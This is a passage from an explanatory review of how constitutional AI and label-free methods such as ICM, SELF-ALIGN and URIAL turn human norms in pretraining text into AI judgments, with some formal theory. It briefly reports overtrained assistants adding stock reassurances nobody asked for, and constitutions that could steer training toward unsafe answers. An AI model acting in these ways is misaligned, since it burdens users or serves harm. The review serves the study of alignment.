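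Separate evidence suggests that models can recognise harm without any labels. In an appendix to the constitutional AI paper, Bai and colleagues gave 254 red-team conversations to language models that had received no human feedback or task-specific training, and asked them whether the assistant had behaved harmfully or ethically. Worked examples and written reasoning both improved the results considerably. The test was fairly easy, because it included only conversations that two people had placed at the same extreme of the harmfulness scale.

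Askell and colleagues noticed something similar in 2021. None of the 14 fictional conversations they gave their models showed an assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The models still often avoided harmful behavior, apparently because this fit the character of the polite, considerate assistant in the conversations.

RLHF also left some patterns from pretraining largely intact. Bai, Jones and colleagues measured how strongly their models associated 76 occupations with men or women. The associations after RLHF correlated very strongly with those before it.

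The best explanation is that the model got its concept of harm mostly from pretraining, and the helpfulness labels made it ready to apply that concept when told to. The labels probably also added something to its idea of mild harm, which overlaps with rudeness and dishonesty.

### Starting from other models

Critique and revision work only if the revised reply is better than the original. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) writes this as *R*(revision) > *R*(original), where *R* is a score for how well a reply fits the intended values. A model can fail to meet this condition because it doesn't recognise what is wrong with a reply, or because it recognises the problem but can't write anything better.

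Small models seem to have more trouble with the writing. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, the replication with Llama 3-8B, constitutional training reduced the success rate of attacks by 40.8% but also lowered the helpfulness score by 9.8%. The final model showed clear signs of model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when a model trains on model-generated text. Xue Zhang, the paper's author, suggests that a small model's outputs are not good enough for it to improve by learning from them. Anthropic's 2022 model was more than six times as large.

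*How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) separates recognition from application more clearly. The small models in this study could still detect harm on SafetyBench, a safety test, but varied a lot in how well they criticised their own replies. Llama-based models did best, particularly one trained in step-by-step reasoning. This fits the idea that pretraining supplies the concept of harm and later training supplies the ability to use it, but doesn't prove it, since the models also differed in architecture and pretraining.

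With a capable enough model, critique and revision can help without further training. *Statutory AI* (2026) ran four rounds of it and used the revised replies as they were. Two AI judges, one of them GPT-5, rated the replies. The share they rated vulnerable fell by at least 42 percentage points with constitutional principles, and by at least 52 points after a further stage based on legal norms. But the results were uneven, and in one comparison a judge still rated 42.8% of replies vulnerable after the constitutional stage. The judges were commercial or otherwise post-trained models, so they had probably learned from human feedback.

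Replications like these can weaken the original claim about labels. Anthropic's starting model was not trained on harm comparisons, but many downloadable instruction-tuned models have had safety training. Meta, for example, trained its instruction-tuned Llama 3 models on human preferences about safety as well as helpfulness. A developer who applies constitutional AI to one of these models may collect no harm labels but still benefit from Meta's.

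### What the laboratories disclose

OpenAI uses a related method, deliberative alignment, for its reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. This method also starts from a model trained to be helpful but not to be safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this an "unaligned reasoning model". OpenAI gives the model written safety specifications for different categories of request and collects the reasoning it produces about them. It then uses supervised training and reinforcement learning on this reasoning to teach the model to think about safety in a similar way. According to the survey, this worked better than earlier methods.

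As in constitutional AI, people write the rules and a helpful-only model works out how they apply to each case. OpenAI's new model differs in that it also learns the reasoning that connects a rule to an answer. In both methods, human labels may have helped make the starting model able to follow the rules, even if nobody labelled any replies as harmful.

Anthropic still uses human feedback alongside AI feedback. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a technical report published with the models, lists human feedback, constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits among the company's training methods. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic says that it draws on the document when generating and grading training data. This use is broader than choosing between two replies and includes teaching the model about the document itself.

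These documents leave out most of what an outsider would need to repeat the analysis of the 2022 experiment. Anthropic doesn't say how many human comparisons it used, what instructions it gave the raters, or how it divided topics between human and AI feedback. It also doesn't say which model acts as judge, or whether that model was earlier trained on human labels about harm. In 2022 the company published the counts, the principles, the worked examples and a survey of the raters. A reader can establish that human labels were used in training a current Claude model, but not whether they influenced the judge's verdicts on harm.

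## Training a judge without human labels

Even with the plain judge, the 2022 experiment depended on human helpfulness labels. Bai and colleagues expected extensive prompting could replace those labels too, and other researchers soon tried this with publicly available base models. Starting in 2025, a team at Anthropic went further and had base models label their own training data.

### Prompts in place of labels

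The first large attempt came five months after the constitutional AI paper, when Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) turned Meta's base model LLaMA-65b into an assistant called Dromedary. Their method, SELF-ALIGN, described in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, used 16 principles, 195 seed prompts and five worked examples, which came to fewer than 300 lines of human writing.

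The base model first expanded the seed prompts into about 367,000 requests. For each one, it read the principles and examples, wrote which principles applied, and answered. In one worked example, a user asks who is president of the United States in 2025. The written thoughts cite the model's 2021 knowledge cutoff and the principles on candour and dated knowledge. Sun and colleagues filtered the results and fine-tuned the base model on 258,878 requests and answers, leaving out the principles so that it would learn to answer this way without reading them.

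On the comparisons that Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021, the base model picked the right answer to 71% of the harmlessness questions and Dromedary to 91%. On the helpfulness questions, the base model scored 83% and Dromedary about 85%. ChatGPT scored 95% on harmlessness and 85% on helpfulness. Dromedary did less well in open-ended conversation, where GPT-4, acting as grader, rated its answers above those of two earlier assistants but not above ChatGPT's.

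Sun and colleagues also wrote that constitutional AI needs a model already trained with RLHF, because the method relies on self-critique. Dromedary consults the principles before it answers and never critiques a finished reply. If they are right, Dromedary's success supports the 2022 expectation only for a procedure other than Bai and colleagues'. The count of 300 lines also excludes 910 short question-and-answer pairs, adapted from another project, that taught Dromedary to identify itself correctly.

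Lin, Ravichander and colleagues used no training at all in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They first measured how much post-training changes a model. They had the post-trained Llama-2-chat answer 1,000 requests, then checked how highly the base model ranked each token in the answers. The token was the base model's first choice 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time. The tokens that differed were mostly stylistic words, such as "Thank" or "However", and words used in refusals and safety warnings.

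These percentages understate how much post-training changes a model's response to harmful requests. The base model was continuing text that the chat model had already begun, and most models will continue with a refusal once a reply starts with an apology. A single different token at the beginning can determine whether the user gets dangerous instructions.

The second part of the study is better evidence. Lin and colleagues tested a method they called URIAL, which puts a short system prompt and three worked examples, 1,011 tokens in all, before each request to a base model. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the answers from 1 to 5. With URIAL, the base version of Llama-2-70b averaged 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 for Meta's RLHF version. The smaller Llama-2-7b averaged 4.33 with URIAL, below the 4.47 for its RLHF version.

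The safety scores matter most here. The 70-billion-parameter base model scored 1.50 with a bare template and 4.88 with the system prompt and a single example. The example was about renewable energy, so the model evidently didn't learn from it which requests are dangerous. The system prompt asked for harmlessness and allowed the assistant to refuse controversial topics, but such a general request only works on a model that already has some idea of harm.

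URIAL still drew on some human feedback. Lin and colleagues adapted the system prompt from Llama-2-chat and wrote their examples in the style of ChatGPT's answers, which they thought people liked partly because of how OpenAI had trained ChatGPT. They also advised against replacing post-training for every task, since tasks such as coding and mathematics may still need it.

### Labels chosen for coherence

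Both methods can turn a base model into a fairly good assistant without preference labels, but neither produces labels for training a preference model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to produce those labels without people, called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM).

The starting point is a set of unlabelled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". ICM looks for the set of True and False labels that makes the most sense as a whole to a base model. It scores a labelled set *D* as

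U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D).

P(D) is the mutual predictability of the labels. To calculate it, the researchers hide one label, show the model all the other claims with their labels, and record the probability it gives to the hidden one. They repeat this for every label and add up the logarithms:

P(D) = sum over all *i* of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims),

where xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. The sum is high if the labels seem to follow from a single idea that the model can pick up from the rest. I(D) counts logical contradictions. For comparisons, the only rule is that "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be True. The constant α sets the weight of predictability against contradictions, and Wen and colleagues started it at 50.

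They illustrate the score with four statements about honesty and code. The best labelling is False, True, False, True, because it contains no contradiction and the labels are more predictable when the second and fourth are both True than when both are False.

The wifi case and the shoplifting case from the 2022 paper can show why. Take these four claims:

1. The reply that recommends the hacking app is less harmful than the one that advises against it.
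2. The reverse of claim 1.
3. The reply with shoplifting tips is less harmful than the one that opposes stealing.
4. The reverse of claim 3.

Suppose the model is given False, True and False for the first three labels. It will probably predict True for the fourth, because the first three favour replies that discourage crime. If it gives each of the four labels a probability of 95% when that label is hidden, P(D) is 4 × log 0.95, or about −0.2. The labelling False, True, True, False has no contradictions either, but it treats theft from shops as acceptable and theft of wifi as wrong. If the model then gives each hidden label a probability of only 50%, P(D) falls to about −2.8. Multiplied by 50, the difference between the two labellings is almost 130 points.

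If labels were scored only on predictability, labelling every claim True would score well, because a model that has seen only True labels will confidently predict True again. The rule against contradictions is meant to prevent this. When the researchers removed the rule, this almost always happened on a dataset of comparisons, but rarely on a dataset of factual questions.

A labelling with every label reversed would also be coherent, but the wording of the claims works against it because pretraining has already shaped how a base model interprets "less harmful". When Wen and colleagues tested this by starting the search from labels that were all wrong, accuracy on factual questions dropped only moderately.

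Nobody can check every possible labelling, because even 100 claims have more than 10³⁰. ICM therefore searches step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, which may be one it has already labelled, and gives it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others.
3. It repairs any contradiction this causes, by trying the consistent options for the two claims and keeping the best-scoring pair.
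4. It keeps the change if *U* has gone up. If *U* has gone down, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in the score and *T* is a "temperature" that falls over time.

The last step, borrowed from simulated annealing, lets the search move away from a poor early guess. With the paper's settings, a change that lowers the score by five points has about a 61% chance of being accepted on the first iteration and about a 2% chance on the thousandth.

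The separate repair step is needed because the score penalises contradictions so lightly. Each contradictory pair counts twice in the paper's formula, so it lowers the score by two points. With α at 50, the search can offset that by raising the probability of one label from 90% to about 94%. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score without repairs left many contradictions in place.

### How good the labels were

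Wen and colleagues then trained base models on the labels ICM had produced and compared them with models trained on each dataset's official answers, called "golden" labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Supplied labels | Kind of supplied label |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| TruthfulQA: is this answer true? | 90.9% | 92.0% | golden |
| GSM8K: is this maths solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% | golden |
| Alpaca: which response is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% | one person's judgment |
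| Blog posts: which author is male? | 79.7% | 80.5% | golden |

Alpaca is the closest of these to what a constitutional judge does, and the model did better on it without human labels than with them. The right answers in the test were the majority votes of four people, while each human training label came from one person, so the result doesn't show that the model judges better than people do. It shows that the labels a base model finds coherent predict majority opinion slightly better than individual opinions do. We would expect this if the model had absorbed common opinion from its corpus and if human labels are as noisy as Lambert describes.

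Wen and colleagues added random errors to correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models learned much less from these labels than from ICM's. Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) found the same with opinion surveys in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, with a difference of about eight percentage points. Coherent labels seem to teach a model one consistent idea, including where that idea is wrong.

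Other researchers have had trouble repeating the results. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), ran the official code with settings that Wen and colleagues confirmed. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then collapsed to about 46% before the search had finished a batch of 256. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65%. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

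Shrivastava and colleagues also questioned the TruthfulQA score. Wen and colleagues say the consistency rule for that dataset forbids marking two different answers to the same question as correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule used the official answers. It counted two responses as consistent only if their assigned labels matched when the true labels matched and differed when the true labels differed. If a question has several false answers and the model can easily tell that one is false, this rule reveals that the others are false too. Leaked labels may therefore account for some of the 90.9% score.

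But the same researchers found that much simpler methods come close to ICM on Alpaca and GSM8K. On Alpaca, a base model given a single worked example with a random label came within one percentage point of its performance with several correctly labelled examples. The example apparently showed the model what the task was, and the model needed no help with the judgment. The replication therefore weakens the case for ICM in particular, but it adds evidence that base models can already compare answers roughly as people do. That evidence is limited, because with more than ten times as much data, models trained on golden labels improved by about ten percentage points, while most of the label-free methods didn't improve at all.

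### A label-free assistant

In their most ambitious test, reported in the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues trained a whole assistant using two small Claude models. The assistant trained on ICM labels won 60% of its comparisons with one trained on human labels, but both were far worse than the Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic released.

For the revised version, the researchers used the base model of Claude 4 Sonnet. They took 5,000 comparisons from the data that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models and removed the human labels. These conversations can run to thousands of tokens, so the base model couldn't read them all at once. The researchers adapted ICM by dividing the data into parts, fine-tuning a model on all but one part, and having it relabel the remaining part.

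They then trained one preference model on the ICM labels and another on Anthropic's human labels for the same comparisons, and used each to train an assistant with 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one trained with ICM labels was better at chat and safety and worse at maths and code.

This pattern fits the idea of inherited judgment quite well. People write constantly about what is rude, cruel or dangerous, so a base model has plenty to draw on. But whether a particular program works is a fact about that program, and common opinion is little help in determining it. The preference models' own results on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, also support this idea. The model trained on 5,000 human labels was better on average and had a clear advantage on two difficult sets. On one of these, a mathematics set, it scored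 66%, while most of the other models were close to guessing.

One of Anthropic's production preference models, built on Claude 4 Opus and probably trained on human labels, scored the assistants. If its scores reflected the preferences of the people who labelled the 5,000 comparisons, it may have favoured the human-label assistant, which would make the tie more impressive. It could also have missed faults that both assistants shared. Blind ratings by people, like those used in 2022, would have been a more independent check.

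Even with that reservation, this is close to the removal test for human labels on a whole system. The researchers removed the labels from the preference model's training but kept the comparisons, and the finished assistant was about as good. They did not remove every influence of human feedback, since the base model may have read other assistants' replies during pretraining.

### Moral judgments

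Much of what "helpful and harmless" covers is not moral. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to explicitly moral questions, using four base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

The main dataset was Norm Bank, about 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers on everyday conduct, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. On a sample of 2,024 judgments, ICM labels agreed with the crowdworkers at least 81% of the time for every model. The chat versions of the same models agreed less often, even though companies had post-trained them.

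A second dataset, ETHICS, divides its questions by moral theory. ICM did best on commonsense morality, where it raised the accuracy of one small model from 67% to 96%. On utilitarian questions, which ask for the more pleasant of two situations, the same model only went from 49% to 60%. In one pair, a child either giggles throughout a game of hide and seek or gets tired enough from it to nap without whining. People don't have a settled view on which is more pleasant, so the model may have had little to learn about it from pretraining text.

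Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a preference model. They used ICM to label 4,000 of about 199,000 Norm Bank examples, trained a first model on these to label the rest, and then trained a second model on the whole set. The second model was right on 71.3% to 75.4% of unseen examples, which the researchers describe as close to a model trained on human labels. After 10,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, the assistant trained against it won 71.7% of comparisons with the assistant trained against the human-label model.

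That last figure is hard to interpret because the paper does not state who or what picked the winners. If it was one of the two preference models, the result is weak evidence about morality. Another baseline is also a problem, because the paper describes the models fine-tuned on human labels as starting from chat versions, while those fine-tuned on ICM labels started from base versions. A difference between them could come from the labels or from the chat versions' earlier post-training.

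They also report a large reduction in social bias. The test applies each of 38 statements about human rights to 213 groups, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Base models gave a wrong answer in about 12% of cases, chat models in about 10%, and ICM in 4.1%. But ICM favors labels that are predictable from one another, and the versions of each statement differ only in the group they name, so once most groups are labeled True, the rest tend to be labeled True as well. The method may have reduced bias simply by making the models' answers more uniform. That is an improvement on this test, but it would be less welcome where groups' situations do differ.

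The best-supported finding is that these models agreed with crowdworkers on most of a large set of moral judgments without being trained on any of those judgments as labels. This is good evidence that the norms were already in the base models, but not that they are correct.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that they expected ICM to fail. They imagined a person who likes poems about the sun, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun". They always counted that poem as the right answer. They told the base model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

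The model could surely tell which poem mentioned the sun. Given a hundred correctly labelled pairs, it would probably have learned to prefer that poem, so those labels would have scored well for mutual predictability. But labels that favoured the sea, rhyme or shorter lines might have scored well too. Nothing in the question singled out the sun, and people who write about good poetry don't usually judge a poem by whether it mentions it.

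*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, makes this point more formally. It proves that maximising coherence amounts to preferring the behaviour with the shortest description, where the pretrained model determines what counts as short. For the question "which poem is better?", ordinary ideas of quality have a shorter description than a private fondness for the sun.

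A base model can supply a salient concept, one it already represents well enough to apply when a question calls for it, but not a decision that somebody made and didn't write down. Anthropic's 2022 instruction to mark down evasive answers was such a decision, since plenty of sensible people would be content with a polite refusal. Asking a judge only which answer is less harmful doesn't convey Anthropic's preference. Adding one sentence to the constitution could, just as one sentence about the sun would probably have solved the poem task.

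Even when a model is familiar with a concept, its labels can also follow a more prominent one instead. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave a base model public statements and asked whether each was factually correct. Under nearly every method they tried, the labels matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. When the question was whether news comments were sexually explicit, most methods' labels matched toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness. In place of ICM, the researchers ran a method that needs less compute and had given labels of similar accuracy, so ICM itself might do better.

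For a constitutional judge, this is more worrying than the poems. A developer would soon notice a judge that guesses at random, but could easily miss one that marks down rude answers when the principle is about dangerous ones. Rudeness and danger often go together, so that judge would be right much of the time, and its labels would look coherent.

Coherence also depends on whose opinions are in the corpus. Mahbub and colleagues used ICM to infer how people in different countries would answer survey questions. They showed a chat model the inferred answers as examples and had it predict further ones. On average, this worked as well as showing it the real survey answers (71.7% against 71.2%). But the examples did not significantly improve predictions for Nigeria or Russia, and they made predictions for Brazil worse. The researchers suspect that the method works worst for populations that the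 pretraining data covers sparsely or unrepresentatively. For such groups, they found that asking people the questions the model was least certain about helped more than collecting the same number of answers at random.

### What people still supply

In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Wen and colleagues wrote that ICM "does not obviate the need for human input", because it gives a developer only limited control over the model's behaviour.

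People still have to describe the task. For the first assistant, the description was a single question, "which response is more helpful, harmless, and honest?", and choosing each of those adjectives was a decision about what to value. People also choose the requests and the pairs of responses, which determines the cases the model judges. For the Claude assistants, these came from a dataset Anthropic had built for human labelling. People also write the consistency rules, and a detail in one such rule may have raised the score on TruthfulQA.

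The researchers suggest using ICM inside constitutional AI. For each principle, a base model would label which of two responses follows it better, and a preference model would learn from those labels. People would write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended, probably with help from other AI systems.

That check is difficult without any human labels. In the failed replication on Alpaca, the labels were about 75% accurate at one point and worse than guessing soon afterwards. Shrivastava and colleagues could see this only because they had human answers to compare them with. A developer who had collected none would not have known when to stop the search. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures can go unnoticed until something goes badly wrong, particularly on tasks where people can't judge the answers. For tasks that people can judge, a few hundred human labels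 kept out of training would be enough to detect a collapse like the one on Alpaca.

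## How human norms in text can become AI verdicts

A base model can label answers much as people do, but it isn't obvious why training on those labels should improve a model. Why would the model write the answer recommending the hacking app if it could already identify that answer as worse, and how would its labels help if it couldn't?

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) relates this puzzle to the data-processing inequality, the theorem in information theory that processing data cannot add information about its source. Software can sharpen a blurred photo of a number plate, but it can't recover a digit that left no trace in the image. Likewise, labels that a model computes from its own weights can't contain more information about human values than the weights do.

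In constitutional AI, people supply the principles and some other text, but most of the information behind the model's verdicts must already be in the model. Training on those verdicts must change how the model uses that information.

### When checking is easier than writing

Huang and colleagues observe that language models are often better at checking answers than at producing them. A model can easily calculate the probability of a given answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can take an impractical amount of computation. The model can instead write many answers, score them, and learn to give the high-scoring ones straight away, which the researchers call "sharpening". In one test, they drew 50 answers to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. Across six tasks and seven models, this was often more accurate than choosing the most likely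 token at each step.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to produce better solutions didn't naturally make it better at checking them, but training it only to check solutions also made it better at producing them.

This explanation suits mathematics, where a correct answer may be hard to find, but it fits the wifi case less well. "Don't hack your neighbour's network" is easy to write, and the helpful-only model wrote something like it as soon as the researchers asked for a revision.

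### The latent value hypothesis

In *Why Does RLAIF Work At All?*, Young (2026) proposes the latent value hypothesis, an explanation meant for values. According to this hypothesis, pretraining leaves human values in a model's internal representations, but the model hardly uses them when it simply continues text. A constitution leads the model to use them when it judges, and training on the verdicts then connects them to what the model writes.

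The mathematical version treats a representation as a list of numbers. A "direction" is a list of weights of the same length. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives a score, written here with a dot. Young uses four such lists:

- *h* is the model's representation of a response to a given prompt.
- v∗, the value direction, contains the weights that best recover how safe the response really is.
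- *w*, the generation direction, contains the weights that determine how likely the base model is to write the response.
- v_c contains the weights that the judge uses when it reads constitution *c*.

Young assumes that all three scores are linear:

true safety: S = h · v∗ + ε

generation: log P(response) = h · w + a term that depends only on the prompt

judgment: P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(h_B · v_c − h_A · v_c))

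The error ε covers whatever affects safety but is not represented in *h*. The judgment formula links scores to choices as a preference model does, with h · v_c as the score.

Suppose a developer now trains the model to earn a high score from the judge, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the original model. By a standard result, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

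log P(response after training) = h · w + (1/β)(h · v_c) + a term for the prompt

= h · (w + λv_c) + a term for the prompt,

where λ = 1/β. Training has shifted the generation direction from *w* to w + λv_c. (Young's λ is the inverse of a penalty weight, whereas the λ in Anthropic's 2022 reward formula was itself a penalty weight.)

On this account, the model uses the same representation to write and to judge but weights it differently for each task, and training adds the weighting for judging to the weighting for writing. Training can do this without adding any information about values.

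### When training helps

For a small λ, Young shows that the average safety of the model's responses changes by about

λ × Cov(h · v_c, h · v∗).

The covariance is taken over the responses the model gives before training. It is positive if responses the judge scores higher also tend to be safer. If representations vary equally in all directions, the condition is that v_c and v∗ are less than 90 degrees apart.

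The condition in Young's abstract, that v_c must match true values better than *w* does, is stricter than the theorem needs. A mediocre judge also improves the model slightly if its scores have some positive relation to safety.

However, the theorem covers only small shifts. Anthropic's penalty weight of 0.001 in April 2022 would correspond to a λ of 1,000. A model trained all the way to the optimum for that λ would almost always produce the responses the judge scores highest. A positive relation across ordinary responses doesn't guarantee that those top-scoring responses are good.

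Young also has to explain why the judge's direction should be closer to true values than the writer's. Young argues that if only a small fraction η of the pretraining corpus concerns values, the overlap between *w* and v∗ will be about η, whereas the overlap between v_c and v∗ should be close to 1 because a constitution refers to harm directly. But Young assumes the second figure and supports the first with an intuition about dilution rather than a derivation. A simpler reason to expect some gap is that a base model is trained to predict whatever people wrote, including hacking tutorials, so its probabilities reflect how common a reply is more than how good it is.

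### An example in two dimensions

Young illustrates the shift with representations that contain just two numbers. Safety depends only on the first, so v∗ = (1, 0). The second stands for everything else that makes a response likely. The base model mostly ignores safety, with w = (0.1, 0.995), while a good constitution activates v_c = (0.95, 0.31). With λ = 1, the new direction is

(0.1 + 0.95, 0.995 + 0.31) = (1.05, 1.305).

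Rescaled to length one, this is about (0.63, 0.78), so the overlap with v∗ has risen from 0.1 to 0.63. A bad constitution that activates (−0.8, 0.6) instead gives (−0.7, 1.595), or about (−0.40, 0.92) after rescaling, so the model favours unsafe responses.

The wifi answers can be placed in the same space. Suppose answer A, which recommends the app, is at (−1, 1), and answer B, which advises against hacking, is at (1, 0.8). B is much safer but slightly less typical of the text the model learned from. If the model had to give one of these two answers, the formulas would produce these results:

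| | Generation direction | Overlap with v∗ (rescaled) | Chance of answer B |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | (0.1, 0.995) | 0.10 | 50% |
| After training, good constitution | (1.05, 1.305) | 0.63 | 86% |
| After training, bad constitution | (−0.7, 1.595) | −0.40 | 15% |

The positions of the two answers in the representation never change. They differed from the start, but the base model's weights for safety and typicality happened to cancel out.

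### What a judge cannot recover

Even a perfect constitution, with v_c equal to v∗, can't give the judge access to ε. Young uses ρ for the correlation between the part of safety that the representation encodes and safety itself, and σ_S for how much safety varies between responses (its standard deviation). The shortfall, compared with a judge who sees true safety, is at least

(1 − ρ)σ_S / √π.

The formula comes from a choice between two random responses. Always picking the safer one gains σ_S/√π, or about 0.56σ_S, over picking at random. A judge limited to what the representation encodes gains only ρ times as much, so if ρ is 0.9, it loses a tenth of the possible gain. Young states the result for trained models in general but works through only this two-response case.

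Collecting more verdicts from the same judge doesn't reduce the shortfall. Suppose a word became an insult after the developer had gathered the pretraining corpus. The judge may rate a response that uses the word as just as polite as one that avoids it, however many comparisons it makes. Young expects the same problem with novel dilemmas and norms specific to one culture, and recommends human feedback for them. Young suggests that AI feedback could handle "the 95% of cases where pretraining knowledge suffices", but gives no source for the figure.

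The wording of a constitution can impose a separate limit, because a model may encode a value perfectly and still not apply it if nothing in the prompt brings it up. This probably explains the failure with poems about the sun.

### Harmful constitutions

People have written a great deal against cruelty and fraud, but also a fair amount in favour of them. If pretraining encodes both kinds of norms, a constitution could activate a direction that points away from v∗, and training on the resulting verdicts would make the model worse. Young proves that such constitutions exist, assuming that some prompt can activate the antisocial direction.

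The assumption seems safe, and the argument may hold even without antisocial text. A judge that can pick the less harmful of two answers can probably also use the same concept of harm to pick the more harmful one when instructed to.

Few people could exploit this, because doing so requires access to a developer's training process. Young is more concerned about well-meant wording. Principles that stress "authenticity" or "not being preachy" might favour unsafe answers without anyone noticing. Anthropic used such wording in 2022 when it warned against preachy replies, though it also asked for harmlessness in the same principles.

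Young recommends testing how a constitution affects a model's behaviour, since reading the text isn't enough, and possibly combining several constitutions so that none has too much influence. Anthropic drew a principle at random for each comparison, which already gives some protection of that kind.

### Weak points in the argument

Young reports no new experiments and draws instead on earlier findings, such as a direction linked to refusal in base models and better results from larger judges. These findings fit the hypothesis but were already known when Young formulated it.

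The most serious gap in Young's theory is that it doesn't model how the constitution's text, used as a prompt, selects the direction v_c. Young acknowledges that the theory therefore can't predict which constitutions will work. This also makes it too easy to apply after the fact, because any success can be attributed to overlap between v_c and v∗, and any failure to a lack of overlap.

The result does not depend much on the assumption that safety is linear. In an appendix, Young replaces h · v∗ with any smooth function of *h* and gets nearly the same condition, that the judge's scores must correlate with true safety across the model's responses. This condition applies to any judge, including a crowdworker. The hypothesis's distinctive claim is that the correlation comes from pretraining, but this is an assumption in the mathematics. The better evidence for it is experimental, including the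 label-free training of base models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also finds that preference models differ in their values according to their base model.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing whether directions matter in training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time. After each run, they measured how the model's behaviour changed on the other values. They also extracted a direction for each value from the model's activations by comparing responses that support the value with responses that oppose it.

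If training on one value moves a model along that value's direction, it should also strengthen values with similar directions. The measured effects fit this prediction to some extent. Their rank correlation with similarity was 0.45 for the best methods based on activations, where 0 means no relation and about 0.89 was the highest possible for any symmetric measure of similarity. The correlation was only 0.05 when similarity was measured between the values' written descriptions. This supports Young's warning that the text of a constitution is a poor guide to its effects.

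The models' maps of which values resemble which were also very similar, with an average correlation of 0.84, as one would expect if the models had absorbed similar norms from similar text. But Liu and colleagues didn't have the models judge their own answers under a constitution, so they tested only the geometry, not the whole hypothesis.

### More than one value

Young's main argument uses a single value direction, v∗, although people disagree about what is harmful and a developer usually wants several things at once. An appendix gives each value its own direction, so the outcome depends on the angles between them. If the directions for helpfulness and harmlessness are 60 degrees apart, any shift within a 120-degree range improves both. At 120 degrees apart, the range shrinks to 60 degrees, and if the directions are exactly opposed, no constitution can improve both.

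For dangerous requests, helpfulness may well be negatively correlated with harmlessness, as Anthropic's preference models trained only on helpfulness tended to favour the more harmful reply.

Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, tested how far a single direction in a model's activations can represent many conflicts between values. They gave five instruction-tuned models requests that set two of ten values against each other, such as privacy against autonomy. They derived a shared direction from the activations on some pairs of values, then used it to predict which value a response would favour on a pair they had left out. The average score was between 0.69 and 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

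So one axis represents much of these value conflicts, but not all. It worked best when one of the values was helpfulness or autonomy, and less well when both were protective, such as honesty and privacy. The axis may mostly reflect how far a response goes along with the user. All five models had been through post-training, so the study doesn't show whether pretraining created the axis.

Some qualities are best in a middle amount, so no fixed direction is right for them. Young gives the examples of assertiveness, formality and level of detail. Suppose *x* is the amount of warning in a reply, the ideal amount is 3, and quality is −(x − 3)². If the judge always favors more warning, a model that starts at 1 improves from −4 to 0 as it moves up to 3, then falls back to −4 by the time it reaches 5.

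This is a problem for harmlessness training, as Anthropic found when its overtrained assistants kept adding stock reassurances. Young accepts that the theory doesn't cover such cases.

### A reward function inside the model

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, use the model's token probabilities instead of a separate judge. They use inverse reinforcement learning to argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with examples of behaviour and works out what reward would explain them, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for behaviour that earns it. Here the examples are the texts people wrote.

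For each possible next token *a* after a text *s*, the model computes a number called a logit and converts the logits into probabilities:

P(a | s) = e^(logit of a) / the sum of e^(logit) over all tokens.

In a common form of reinforcement learning, an ideal agent chooses its actions by the same formula, with Q(s, a) in place of the logit. Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and continues well. Li and colleagues therefore read the logits as Q. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum in the formula, which measures how promising the text is so far. The reward for one token is its Q minus the value of the text it leads to, s′:

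r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′) = log P(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When these rewards are added up over a whole response, each V cancels against the next, apart from the one for the prompt:

total reward = log P(response | prompt) + V(prompt).

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so the hidden reward function ranks two answers only by the probability the model assigns to each.

In Young's notation, this amounts to using *w* as the judge's direction. Training then moves the model from *w* to *w* + λ*w*, which points in the same direction, so the model becomes more likely to write what it already tended to write. In the two-dimensional example, the overlap with v∗ would stay at 0.1 and the two wifi answers would remain equally likely.

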